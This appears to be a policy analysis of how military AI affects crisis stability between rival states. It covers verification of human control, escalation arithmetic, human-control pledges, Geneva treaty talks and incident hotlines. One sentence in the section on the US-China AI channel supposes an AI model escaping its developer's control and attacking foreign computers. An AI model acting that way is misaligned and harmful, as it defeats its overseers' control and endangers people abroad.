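Military AI doesn't consistently favor either attack or defense. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it dangerous to mass vehicles near the front, which helps whichever army is defending. But Ukrainian drones also hit parked Russian bombers in June 2025, an attack in which surprise helped the attacker. Rendall and colleagues report that analysts disagree about the effect on nuclear forces. Some fear that AI could find submarines and mobile launchers, while Fearon expects countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Rendall and colleagues add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire.

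### What an update can change

Physical limits help states recognise defensive weapons, since a fort can't cross a border and a short-range gun can't reach an enemy's capital. Software makes a weapon's purpose harder to judge from its appearance. Eastland's engineers could turn a defensive counter-fire system into a pre-emptive one by changing its trigger from "a shell is in the air" to "a launcher has left its garrison". The guns, radars and crews would stay where they were, and Westland's satellite images would show nothing new.

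It is becoming easier to change what military equipment can do. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, describes militaries moving to "software-defined" equipment, which gains new functions without new hardware. Hardware still sets some limits. For example, a software update could not enable Phalanx, a short-range defensive gun, to attack a distant airfield. Suspicion is greatest over long-range weapons and sensors with several possible uses.

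Arms inspectors faced a similar problem under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, though the two looked alike from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. Experts on both sides could check such a measurement against an agreed standard. No comparable test can show what a military AI system will do, and researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks can't yet provide one that all experts would accept.

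Chinese concerns about American missile defence show how fear can shape a state's judgement of its rival's intentions. The Chinese scholar Jiang (2026) worries that under Golden Dome, the Trump administration's missile-defence project, Starlink satellites could carry interceptors, lasers or jammers. An American official could describe all of this as defensive, but a Chinese planner would see a satellite that can jam as a threat to the satellites China would need for warning and retaliation.

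### Is a human really in control?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Neither government can check whether the other complies, and Russia was not part of the agreement. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep such a promise, because automated decisions might appeal to a weak state that is losing ground.

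For other weapons, it is hard even to say what the promise would mean. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) points out that no universally accepted benchmark exists for deciding whether a weapon is fully autonomous. Westland could truthfully say that an officer supervises its drones without mentioning that the officer has five seconds to object.

Suppose Eastland thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Westland's generals approve every strike, and Westland then announces that they do. Westland would certainly say this if it were true, but might also say it 80 per cent of the time if it were false. The announcement should therefore raise Eastland's estimate only to about 56 per cent. Eastland would learn little more by watching a general approve a strike, because Westland could remove the approval requirement afterwards.

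Secret surveillance has the same weakness. In the 1984 Perimeter test, American intelligence could see two launches but could not tell that the second missile had launched without any action by its crew.

Leaders rarely want to give up control of nuclear weapons, so a rival has some reason to believe them when they say they haven't, even if it can't verify the claim. This reasoning is weaker for front-line drones and air defences, where crews are scarce and seconds matter.

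### Accident or order?

*Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University in Beijing, warns that "system failures may increasingly be seen as hostile intent". As military AI grows more autonomous and opaque, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from an unintended escalation or a deliberate attack.

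Accidental launches can create suspicion between states even without AI. On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed cruise missile that came down in Pakistan. India said nothing publicly for two days, then blamed a technical malfunction. Pakistan rejected the explanation as too simple and asked for a joint investigation. In August India dismissed three officers for not following procedure. Pakistan was suspicious but did not retaliate, which suggests that nuclear rivals can avoid escalation after an unexplained launch, at least when it involves one unarmed missile in peacetime.

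India could eventually name the people responsible and the procedure they broke. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that this kind of reassurance is harder with AI, because a state may be unable to explain why its model failed or guarantee that it won't fail again. A government could also order an attack and blame the software. Kunertova expects such excuses and advises NATO not to move its red lines for them. Holding the red lines fixed would discourage false excuses, but it would also mean treating some real accidents as attacks.

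Outsiders can add to the confusion. Jiang notes that jamming and other reversible attacks are hard to attribute, and that a state might use them in a crisis to probe its rival. If a hacker corrupts the data Westland's drones rely on and they fire on Eastland, Westland may not know what happened either, and its honest denial will sound much like a lie to Eastland.

### When precautions look like preparation

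Suspicion can also grow when machines work properly and officers follow orders. *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026), a commentary by Dennis Phua for RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, distinguishes warning from interpretation. Software can detect unusual movements in seconds, but leaders need longer to work out what those movements mean. In the meantime, leaders may take precautions, which require less certainty than a judgement about the rival's intentions.

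Spreading aircraft over several airfields can be sensible even when an attack is unlikely. If it brings a loss of 1 and saves 50 in an attack, it is worth doing once the chance of attack exceeds 2 per cent, but the rival can see the aircraft move.

Suppose Eastland and Westland both intend only to defend themselves, and each initially puts the chance that the other is about to attack at 2 per cent. Each assumes that a state planning an attack would take any given precaution 90 per cent of the time, and a peaceful state 30 per cent of the time. By Bayes' rule, each precaution one state observes triples its estimate of the odds that the other is about to attack.

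| Step | Move and its purpose | How the other side reads it | Other side's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Westland moves launchers out for a planned exercise | Cover for an attack | 6% |
| 2 | Eastland spreads out its aircraft so that one raid can't destroy them | Aircraft taking up attack positions | 6% |
| 3 | Westland flies more drones along the border to find out why | A search for targets | 16% |
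| 4 | Eastland consults an ally to discourage an attack | A coalition forming | 16% |
| 5 | Westland calls up reservists in case the ally joins in | Mobilisation for war | 36% |
| 6 | Eastland sets its air defences to automatic | Protection against retaliation for a first strike | 36% |
| 7 | Westland starts scattering its launchers so that they survive | The last step before firing | 62% |

With the 40 per cent threshold from the hypothetical crisis, Eastland now bombs the launchers still on the road, although neither government had planned an attack.

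Eastland's mistake is the 30 per cent figure. A peaceful Westland that had just watched Eastland disperse its aircraft and call its ally would be frightened, and might take such precautions 80 per cent of the time. If Eastland used that figure for the three moves that followed its own, its estimate would end at 8 per cent instead of 62. Jervis considered this failure of empathy a major cause of the security dilemma. At a Senate hearing in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with Senator Tom Connally that a nation had no cause to fear the new NATO treaty unless it was planning aggression, a view that made any Soviet objection proof of aggressive intent.

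A warning program would make the same mistake if its designers gave it data on Westland's movements but not on Eastland's. With fast software in both headquarters, a week of such moves could take place in a night.

RSIS suggests four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can the state reverse it if later information changes the assessment?
- Does it create commitments that are hard to undo?
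- Does it narrow future options before leaders are confident that they understand the situation?

Eastland's dispersal is visible but reversible. Consulting the ally is riskier, because the ally may make public promises that Eastland can't withdraw. Eastland can check a second satellite without being seen or committing anyone to anything.

The answers to these questions can change the decision. If dispersing its aircraft also raised the chance of a Westland attack by six percentage points, Eastland should disperse them only when the chance was already above 8 per cent, rather than 2 per cent. The estimate after step 1 was 6 per cent, so in that case Eastland should have waited.

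Phua argues from examples and offers no data on how often precautions backfire. His main example is China's exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, which ended peacefully but left governments unsure whether they were watching a signal, coercion or preparation for war. The false alarms of 1983 and 1995 support his claim that time to reassess is valuable, though he acknowledges they don't show that AI will cause similar crises.

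### How China, Russia and the United States read one another

Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, reviewed more than 50 Chinese academic articles, mostly by people connected with the People's Liberation Army (PLA) or the defence industry. Almost every article that discussed escalation argued that AI would make it harder to control, because AI is fast and unpredictable and commanders might delegate decisions to it.

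This conflicts with established Chinese military theory, which holds that China can control crises and even benefit from them. The articles are not official guidance, and Bresnick saw no sign that the government would soon change its approach. A related study from Georgetown University's CSET, *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, draws on articles from 2020 to 2022, so this literature may not reflect what Chinese officers think now.

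American officials mostly judge China by its conduct. Chinese officials did not answer calls from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, during the spy balloon incident of 2023. Senior American officials have described China's risky manoeuvres near US forces and its refusal to use crisis channels as an attempt to coerce the United States into changing lawful operations. Chinese scholars may fear uncontrolled escalation as much as their American counterparts do, but American officials cannot tell that from unanswered calls.

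Each country also worries that it can't understand the other's AI systems. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, reports a Chinese argument that crises become less stable because these systems are "black boxes" and neither side can predict the other's AI decisions. Nouwens, in *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, argues from outside China that escalation becomes more likely if the PLA automates more of its command, because outsiders won't know how it reaches decisions or on what data.

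Much of the fear concerns AI that finds weapons, rather than AI that decides to fire them. According to Yuan, Chinese analysts think American AI-enabled surveillance could locate China's land- and sea-based nuclear forces for a precision strike. China Brief's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* adds that these analysts expect China to respond with missiles that are more mobile and better at penetrating defences. They also discuss using underwater drones to track American missile submarines. The Pentagon sees China's new warning sensors as a step towards launch on warning.

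Some experts in China dispute the alarming view. Those cited by China Brief argue that drones with conventional explosives can't destroy hardened silos, and that no navy could deploy enough underwater drones to search the oceans. According to an earlier report from CSET, Chinese experts tend to rate American military AI above China's, while many American politicians fear that China will overtake the United States.

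Western assessments of Russian automation are mixed. Kunertova notes that Russia has widely advertised its intention to field military AI. But she also cites a 2025 report by the Institute for the Study of War on Russian and Ukrainian drones, titled *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

Her own study, a joint project of the Atlantic Council and the NATO Office of the Chief Scientist, combined interviews, a closed workshop in Washington and imagined futures. Workshop participants ranked possible responses to an AI-enabled drone attack on the Baltic region. They concluded that the target, damage and casualties mattered more than the use of AI, which did not in itself make an attack more escalatory. They judged nearby enemy troops more escalatory than an AI-powered swarm.

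Kunertova sorts possible futures by whether AI gives militaries a real advantage and whether it makes rivals feel more threatened. She thinks the most likely future is one in which AI brings an advantage without making rivals feel more threatened. In a scenario called "minority report", AI brings no decisive advantage, but hype still frightens everyone, and nuclear powers wrongly believe that routine exercises are cover for pre-emptive strikes at machine speed.

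These are informed guesses, and policy experts in Washington may be poor judges of what would frighten Moscow. The study also recommends "deterrence by ambiguity", in which NATO would hide how its most sensitive AI works. This makes sense against hackers, but it would give Russia and China the same problem that Yuan and Nouwens describe. NATO could ease this tradeoff by keeping the workings of its models secret while disclosing who must approve a strike.

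### Does automation cause the distrust?

Rivalry may explain both the automation and the suspicion. The United States and China disagreed over Taiwan long before either had useful military AI, and a state that expects a war has reason to automate and to distrust its enemy. In another essay in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Dong Ting writes that where trust is low, people assume the worst about anything unclear. Dong's subject is disinformation, but the same habit would affect how a planner interprets a drone's flight path.

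Qi Haotian, a third contributor, argues that military AI competition between the two countries is "not simply" a security dilemma, because each wants to use the technology to shift the balance in its own favour. If Qi is right, some of the suspicion is well founded, and proving that a particular system is defensive would do little to remove it.

Better surveillance can also reassure. Suppose that after step 5 in the exchange above, Eastland's satellites showed that no warheads had left Westland's storage sites. If warheads stay in storage in 90 per cent of exercises but only 10 per cent of real attack preparations, Eastland's estimate of the probability that Westland is preparing to attack would fall from 36 to 6 per cent. Rendall and colleagues suggest that advanced AI could help states monitor arms agreements and make fewer errors of perception. However, a satellite good enough to show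 that the launchers are harmless can also help to destroy them.

Direct measurements of lost trust between states are scarce. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) examines public support for military AI in nine countries, not trust between governments. Schwartz and Horowitz found no significant change in perceived threat when Russia automated its nuclear threat, though their participants already had strong reasons to feel threatened. Academic articles document scholars' concerns but do not establish whether leaders share them or had them before AI.

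The explanations predict different things:

| Explanation | What researchers should find if it is right |
|---|---|
| Automation causes suspicion | Threat assessments worsen after a rival automates, even if nothing else has changed, and improve if it convincingly restores human control |
| Rivalry causes both | Threat assessments worsen before either side automates, and comparable purchases of crewed weapons cause as much alarm |
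| The suspicion is accurate | Secret plans that later become public show that the rival did intend to strike first or expand |

To test whether automation feeds suspicion, it is more useful to compare similar rivals, or one rivalry before and after an automated system appears, than to compare friendly states. If Britain automated its air defences and France stayed calm, that would show that automation doesn't alarm every state, but automation could still make an existing rivalry worse.

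Researchers could also show officers reports of a rival's exercise that differ only in whether the forces are crewed or automated and whether inspectors have confirmed that humans approve each strike. If officers found the automated force more threatening only without that confirmation, the likely cause would be their inability to verify human control. Intelligence assessments would be better evidence, but governments tend to keep them secret for decades.

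## Measures that could slow responses and limit pre-emption

If an automated force alarms a rival mainly because the rival can't tell who controls it, governments can start by promising that humans control it. Such promises, like the rules on autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva, are meant to reduce the pressure on states to automate because a rival might do so. Changing how militaries build their forces and keep them ready could make striking first less attractive. Hotlines and agreements on handling accidents could keep suspicion from growing after something goes wrong.

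### Promises of human control

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi stated that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. The statement is not a treaty and has no procedure for checking compliance. Chinese state television was still citing it in October 2026 (CCTV News, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*), which suggests that Beijing did not see it as a promise to Biden alone.

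In 2022, Britain, France and the United States made a promise broader than the Lima statement, to keep humans involved in actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as carrying it out. The Lima statement requires human control of the decision itself, which a president would still have even if no human had checked the warning software's estimate.

In December 2024 Congress made it American policy that the Pentagon's use of AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear orders. This statement of policy carries no penalty, and it doesn't cover the advice a president receives before giving the order.

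For other weapons, the main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. Its 2023 text requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a human to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attacks, such as Phalanx, are exempt from this review. A machine that chose and bombed launchers by itself would need it, so the rules are looser for interception than for attack.

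The directive is easier to change than a law. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews if the military need is urgent. The Pentagon's new Barrier Removal Board may also be able to waive them, since its powers extend to any requirement not set by law. President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 set a deadline of early September for a revised directive, so the details may soon change. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive and, each year until 2029, the lethal autonomous weapons it approves. American legislators can therefore check compliance much better than Chinese or Russian officials can.

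Russia has made no comparable pledge. Its doctrine says that the president decides on nuclear use, but Perimeter's reported automatic mode would be compatible with that, because leaders would make the decision in advance by switching the system on. In its normal mode, officers reportedly make the final decision, so Russia could promise human control without changing how the system usually works. Russia may be staying silent to keep its enemies uncertain.

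### The Shenzhen understanding

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described an understanding between them that went beyond nuclear weapons. He said they had agreed that humans should be involved in any military decision AI makes, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

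A rule requiring human involvement in every military decision would prevent a ship from leaving its Phalanx gun on automatic. A rule covering only major actions would allow Phalanx and probably Eastland's automated counter-fire, but would prohibit a program from starting an air campaign. Nobody has said what counts as major, and hundreds of small automated replies could add up to a battle even if none of them was a major action.

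China's official account is more general. According to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. The report presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions. It says the two sides will draw up an action plan for their relationship, which could include something more specific on AI.

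Neither government appears to have published an agreed text, and Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither has explained how the understanding will work. The best evidence for it is therefore a television interview with an American official who does not oversee the military. The presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could confirm whether they agreed to the same thing.

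### What should the human be able to do?

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, considers the "human in the loop" principle necessary but insufficient. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball criticizes nuclear powers for having no agreed definitions or means of holding each other to account, and for not seriously discussing how each would apply the principle. Kimball also worries that software will give commanders under pressure a menu of responses that leaves out creative solutions. Even a commander who can reject every option on the menu may not think of the ones left out.

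Automation bias makes the problem worse, since a hurried officer may approve the machine's proposal without checking it. But human review sometimes catches errors. According to CCTV News, CNN reported in September 2026 that an American patrol on the high seas had begun preparing to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report described it as carrying nuclear material. An officer then looked more closely and found that an analyst had written the report with a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

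In this case, one person passed on the machine's mistake and another caught it. The second person had time because merchant ships are slow, and could also examine how the report had been produced. A useful definition of human control would therefore specify how long reviewers have and what evidence they see besides the software's conclusion. It should also require protection for officers who refuse to approve that conclusion, because otherwise they will learn to approve.

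Review takes time, which could increase losses if an attack is real. Suppose software recommends that Eastland strike first, and Eastland's rules require a general to spend twenty minutes checking the evidence. If Westland is about to attack, the delay adds 20 to Eastland's loss. If it isn't, the strike would bring a loss of 60, which the review prevents half the time. If *p* is the probability that Westland is about to attack, the review reduces Eastland's expected loss by 30(1 − *p*) and increases it by 20*p*, so it is worthwhile when *p* is below 60 per cent. If the general is so rushed or so trusting of the software that the review catches only one mistake in ten, it is worthwhile only when *p* is below 23 per cent.

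The calculation favors the review by assuming that the general never stops a justified strike. Still, it shows that the two objections are connected, because if human approval is a formality, as critics say, that is also a reason not to wait for it. A review good enough to justify the delay would answer both objections.

### International rules on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties. On 21 November 2026 those states agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on lethal autonomous weapons by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The mandate doesn't prohibit anything, and it leaves open whether any rules will be binding.

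Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed going further by starting negotiations on a rulebook to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision. Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and negotiators argued over a few words until after four in the morning.

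The opponents of binding rules are major arms producers that want freedom to develop these weapons. The United States and Russia have also long argued that the existing law of war covers them. Mistrust adds to the opposition, because a government that expects its rivals to cheat has little to gain from a ban that it would obey itself. Discussing AI risks in general, Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, said in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) that China and the United States both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing, which makes it hard for them to take strong action together.

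Campaigners fear that armies will adopt autonomous weapons faster than diplomats can write rules for them. They say armies have already used drones that choose and strike targets on their own, but only in a few places. If that is right, states still have a chance to set limits before the weapons become common, but two more years of talks leave less time to do so.

Some observers and former military officials suggest negotiating outside the convention, where no single state could block an agreement. Governments did this for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. But Russia, China and the United States never joined that treaty, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia. If Russia rejected a treaty on autonomous weapons, neighbours that joined would similarly be bound by limits that Russia was not. The treaty could still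 stigmatise the weapons and discourage companies from selling them, as the landmine treaty did for many years.

Even a binding treaty would address only part of the danger. The Geneva talks concern weapons that identify and engage targets. The resulting rules would probably not cover a warning program whose output leads a president to strike first, or a planning program that lists the targets, because neither fires a weapon.

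Compliance would also be difficult to check, because a software update can change what a weapon does and no government will hand its code to a rival. A treaty could instead require each weapon to log who approved a strike and when, so that investigators could reconstruct what happened from records rather than code. A state could forge its logs or refuse to release them, but a refusal after a disputed strike would itself be informative.

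### Slower forces

Not all measures that change how forces are built and kept ready need a treaty, and some would help a state that adopted them alone.

| Measure | Who has accepted it | What a rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Moving away from prompt nuclear launch | The United States says it doesn't rely on prompt launch but keeps the option; China long stored warheads apart from missiles | Satellites may see warheads being moved, but not a change in orders |
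| Independent confirmation of an attack | The United States uses satellites and radars | Whether the sensors exist, but not whether leaders would wait for both |
| Limits on automated counter-fire | None documented | How the guns respond in border clashes |
| Automated firebreaks | None documented | Very little without access to the software |

Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union took steps in this direction in 1991 without waiting for a treaty. In September President George H. W. Bush took American bombers and 450 missiles off alert, and within days Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps for about 500 Soviet missiles.

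A 1994 agreement between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin to stop aiming missiles at each other's countries is a less successful precedent. Crews could restore the old targets within minutes, and neither government could tell whether the other had done so. A promise that software will not launch missiles has the same weaknesses. Physical changes, such as removing warheads from missiles, are more convincing. If technicians need a day to reattach the warheads, a false alarm can't lead to a launch within ten minutes, whatever the software does.

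The usual objection to removing warheads from missiles is that putting them back during a crisis would look like preparation for an attack. Both sides might then race to finish, and whichever finished first would be tempted to strike. Keeping some missiles on submarines at sea reduces this danger, because an attacker could not expect to destroy them even if it struck while the other side's land-based missiles were unarmed.

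Kimball also wants nuclear powers to declare that the sole purpose of their nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack. This would change doctrine more than it would slow responses, and would sit alongside the existing legal limits on pre-emption. The United States and Russia both keep the option of using nuclear weapons in other circumstances. The declaration would rule out nuclear strikes in response to a conventional invasion, but a frightened government might argue that striking missiles about to be launched still served the purpose of deterrence.

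**Independent confirmation.** A state could forbid its commanders to act on a warning from a single sensor, since a second sensor that fails for different reasons can expose most false alarms. Rivals could also supply some of the evidence. In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to open a centre in Moscow where their officers would share data on missile launches, but it never opened. Russian officers would have been unlikely to accept an American assurance that no American missile was coming. But the centre might have helped with an alarm like the one in 1995, which was set off by a research rocket that Washington had no reason to hide.

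Limits on automated counter-fire can work even if only one side adopts them. In the earlier example, the exchange kept growing because each side fired 1.2 shells for every shell it received. If Eastland alone programs its guns to fire 0.7 shells for every shell they receive, each exchange multiplies the fire by 0.7 × 1.2 = 0.84, and the shooting dies out after about 11 shells in total. Any ratio below about 0.83 for Eastland's guns would also end the shooting eventually.

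Eastland could limit its guns' automated return fire and give an officer the authority to lift the limit. The machine could then answer a stray shell, but only a human could escalate. If the first shell opens a real offensive, the limited fire will be too weak to stop it, and Westland could exploit the limit by firing heavily for the first few minutes. Eastland has to weigh the losses it could suffer in those minutes against the risk of starting a war over an accident.

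**Firebreaks.** Kimball suggests that nuclear powers hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead towards nuclear escalation. The proposal doesn't specify a design. In a simple version, targeting software could not propose conventional strikes on listed nuclear missile bases, warning radars and command posts. Senior leaders would have to decide to lift the block, so they would at least know the risk they were taking.

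A no-strike list that covered nuclear sites would guard against attacks that could provoke a nuclear reply. Kimball says India made an attack of this kind on Pakistan in 2025. India denied hitting a suspected nuclear storage site, so even rivals that agreed to spare nuclear sites might dispute which sites count. An enemy that knew the list could also shelter conventional weapons at protected sites. The list would also have to be kept up to date. The American military's database was apparently out of date when missiles hit the school in Minab.

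### Talking before suspicion grows

When a military system malfunctions, the state operating it needs a quick and credible way to tell other states. India took two days to acknowledge its accidental missile launch in 2022, a delay that would be far too long during a crisis.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. Both governments published this commitment, unlike the Shenzhen understanding. The Chinese version in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) closely matches the White House text quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence".

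Commentators compare the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, which opened in August 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline carried encrypted written messages. In a crisis, writing gives translators time to work and leaders time to think.

It is unclear whether the AI channel is working yet. Kevin Rudd, head of the Asia Society, told CCTV News in early October that as far as he knew it was already in use. On 10 November, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

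It is also unclear whether the channel covers weapons. Bessent described warnings about serious incidents involving each country's AI models, which might mean a model that escapes its developer's control and attacks computers abroad. A drone that fires across a border may instead be a matter for the armed forces. They have separate talks, and at the September summit they agreed to conclude, as soon as possible, a memorandum on preventing and handling crises.

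Progress on the memorandum has been slow. Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026) reports that officials from both militaries met on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels. Citing the South China Morning Post, Tserkovny (2026) reports in *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* that divisions within the Trump administration were holding up the talks. China's account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention a signed memorandum.

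Having a channel also doesn't guarantee an answer. Chinese officials ignored the American defence secretary's calls in 2023. Even officials who do answer may not believe what they hear, because a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Actions can make the message more credible, for example if Westland tells Eastland that its drones have malfunctioned and recalls them all within minutes.

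### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In *AI and International Stability*, a 2021 paper for the Center for a New American Security, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested a more specific measure, an international agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. American and Soviet ships and aircraft had been harassing each other for years, and some had collided. The two governments promised that their ships would keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and not aim weapons at each other in mock attacks. Their navies met every year to discuss complaints.

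An agreement on autonomous ships and aircraft could specify how close they may come to another country's forces and what they must do if they lose contact with their operators. It could also require them to signal that nobody is on board, so that a ship's captain would know a strange manoeuvre might not reflect anyone's orders. Each country could name an office for the other to call if one of these craft behaved unexpectedly.

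Requiring drones to keep a minimum distance from ships avoids much of the difficulty of inspecting software. A destroyer's crew can measure whether a drone complies without knowing anything about its code. Programmers can also turn a minimum distance into an exact instruction, which a drone may follow more reliably than an aggressive captain would.

No government has adopted the proposal, and the rules it is modelled on have not always worked. In February 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet waters. The United States and China have had their own rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014, yet American officials still complain of dangerous Chinese manoeuvres. Such rules help much less when one side is trying to intimidate the other than when both want to avoid a clash.

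Clear rules can also make a breach more alarming. If a country's drones have kept their distance from a rival's ships for five years and one suddenly approaches a destroyer, the captain has more reason to suspect an attack than if drones did this every week. An incidents agreement would therefore need both annual meetings between officers and someone on duty who can explain a malfunction within minutes.
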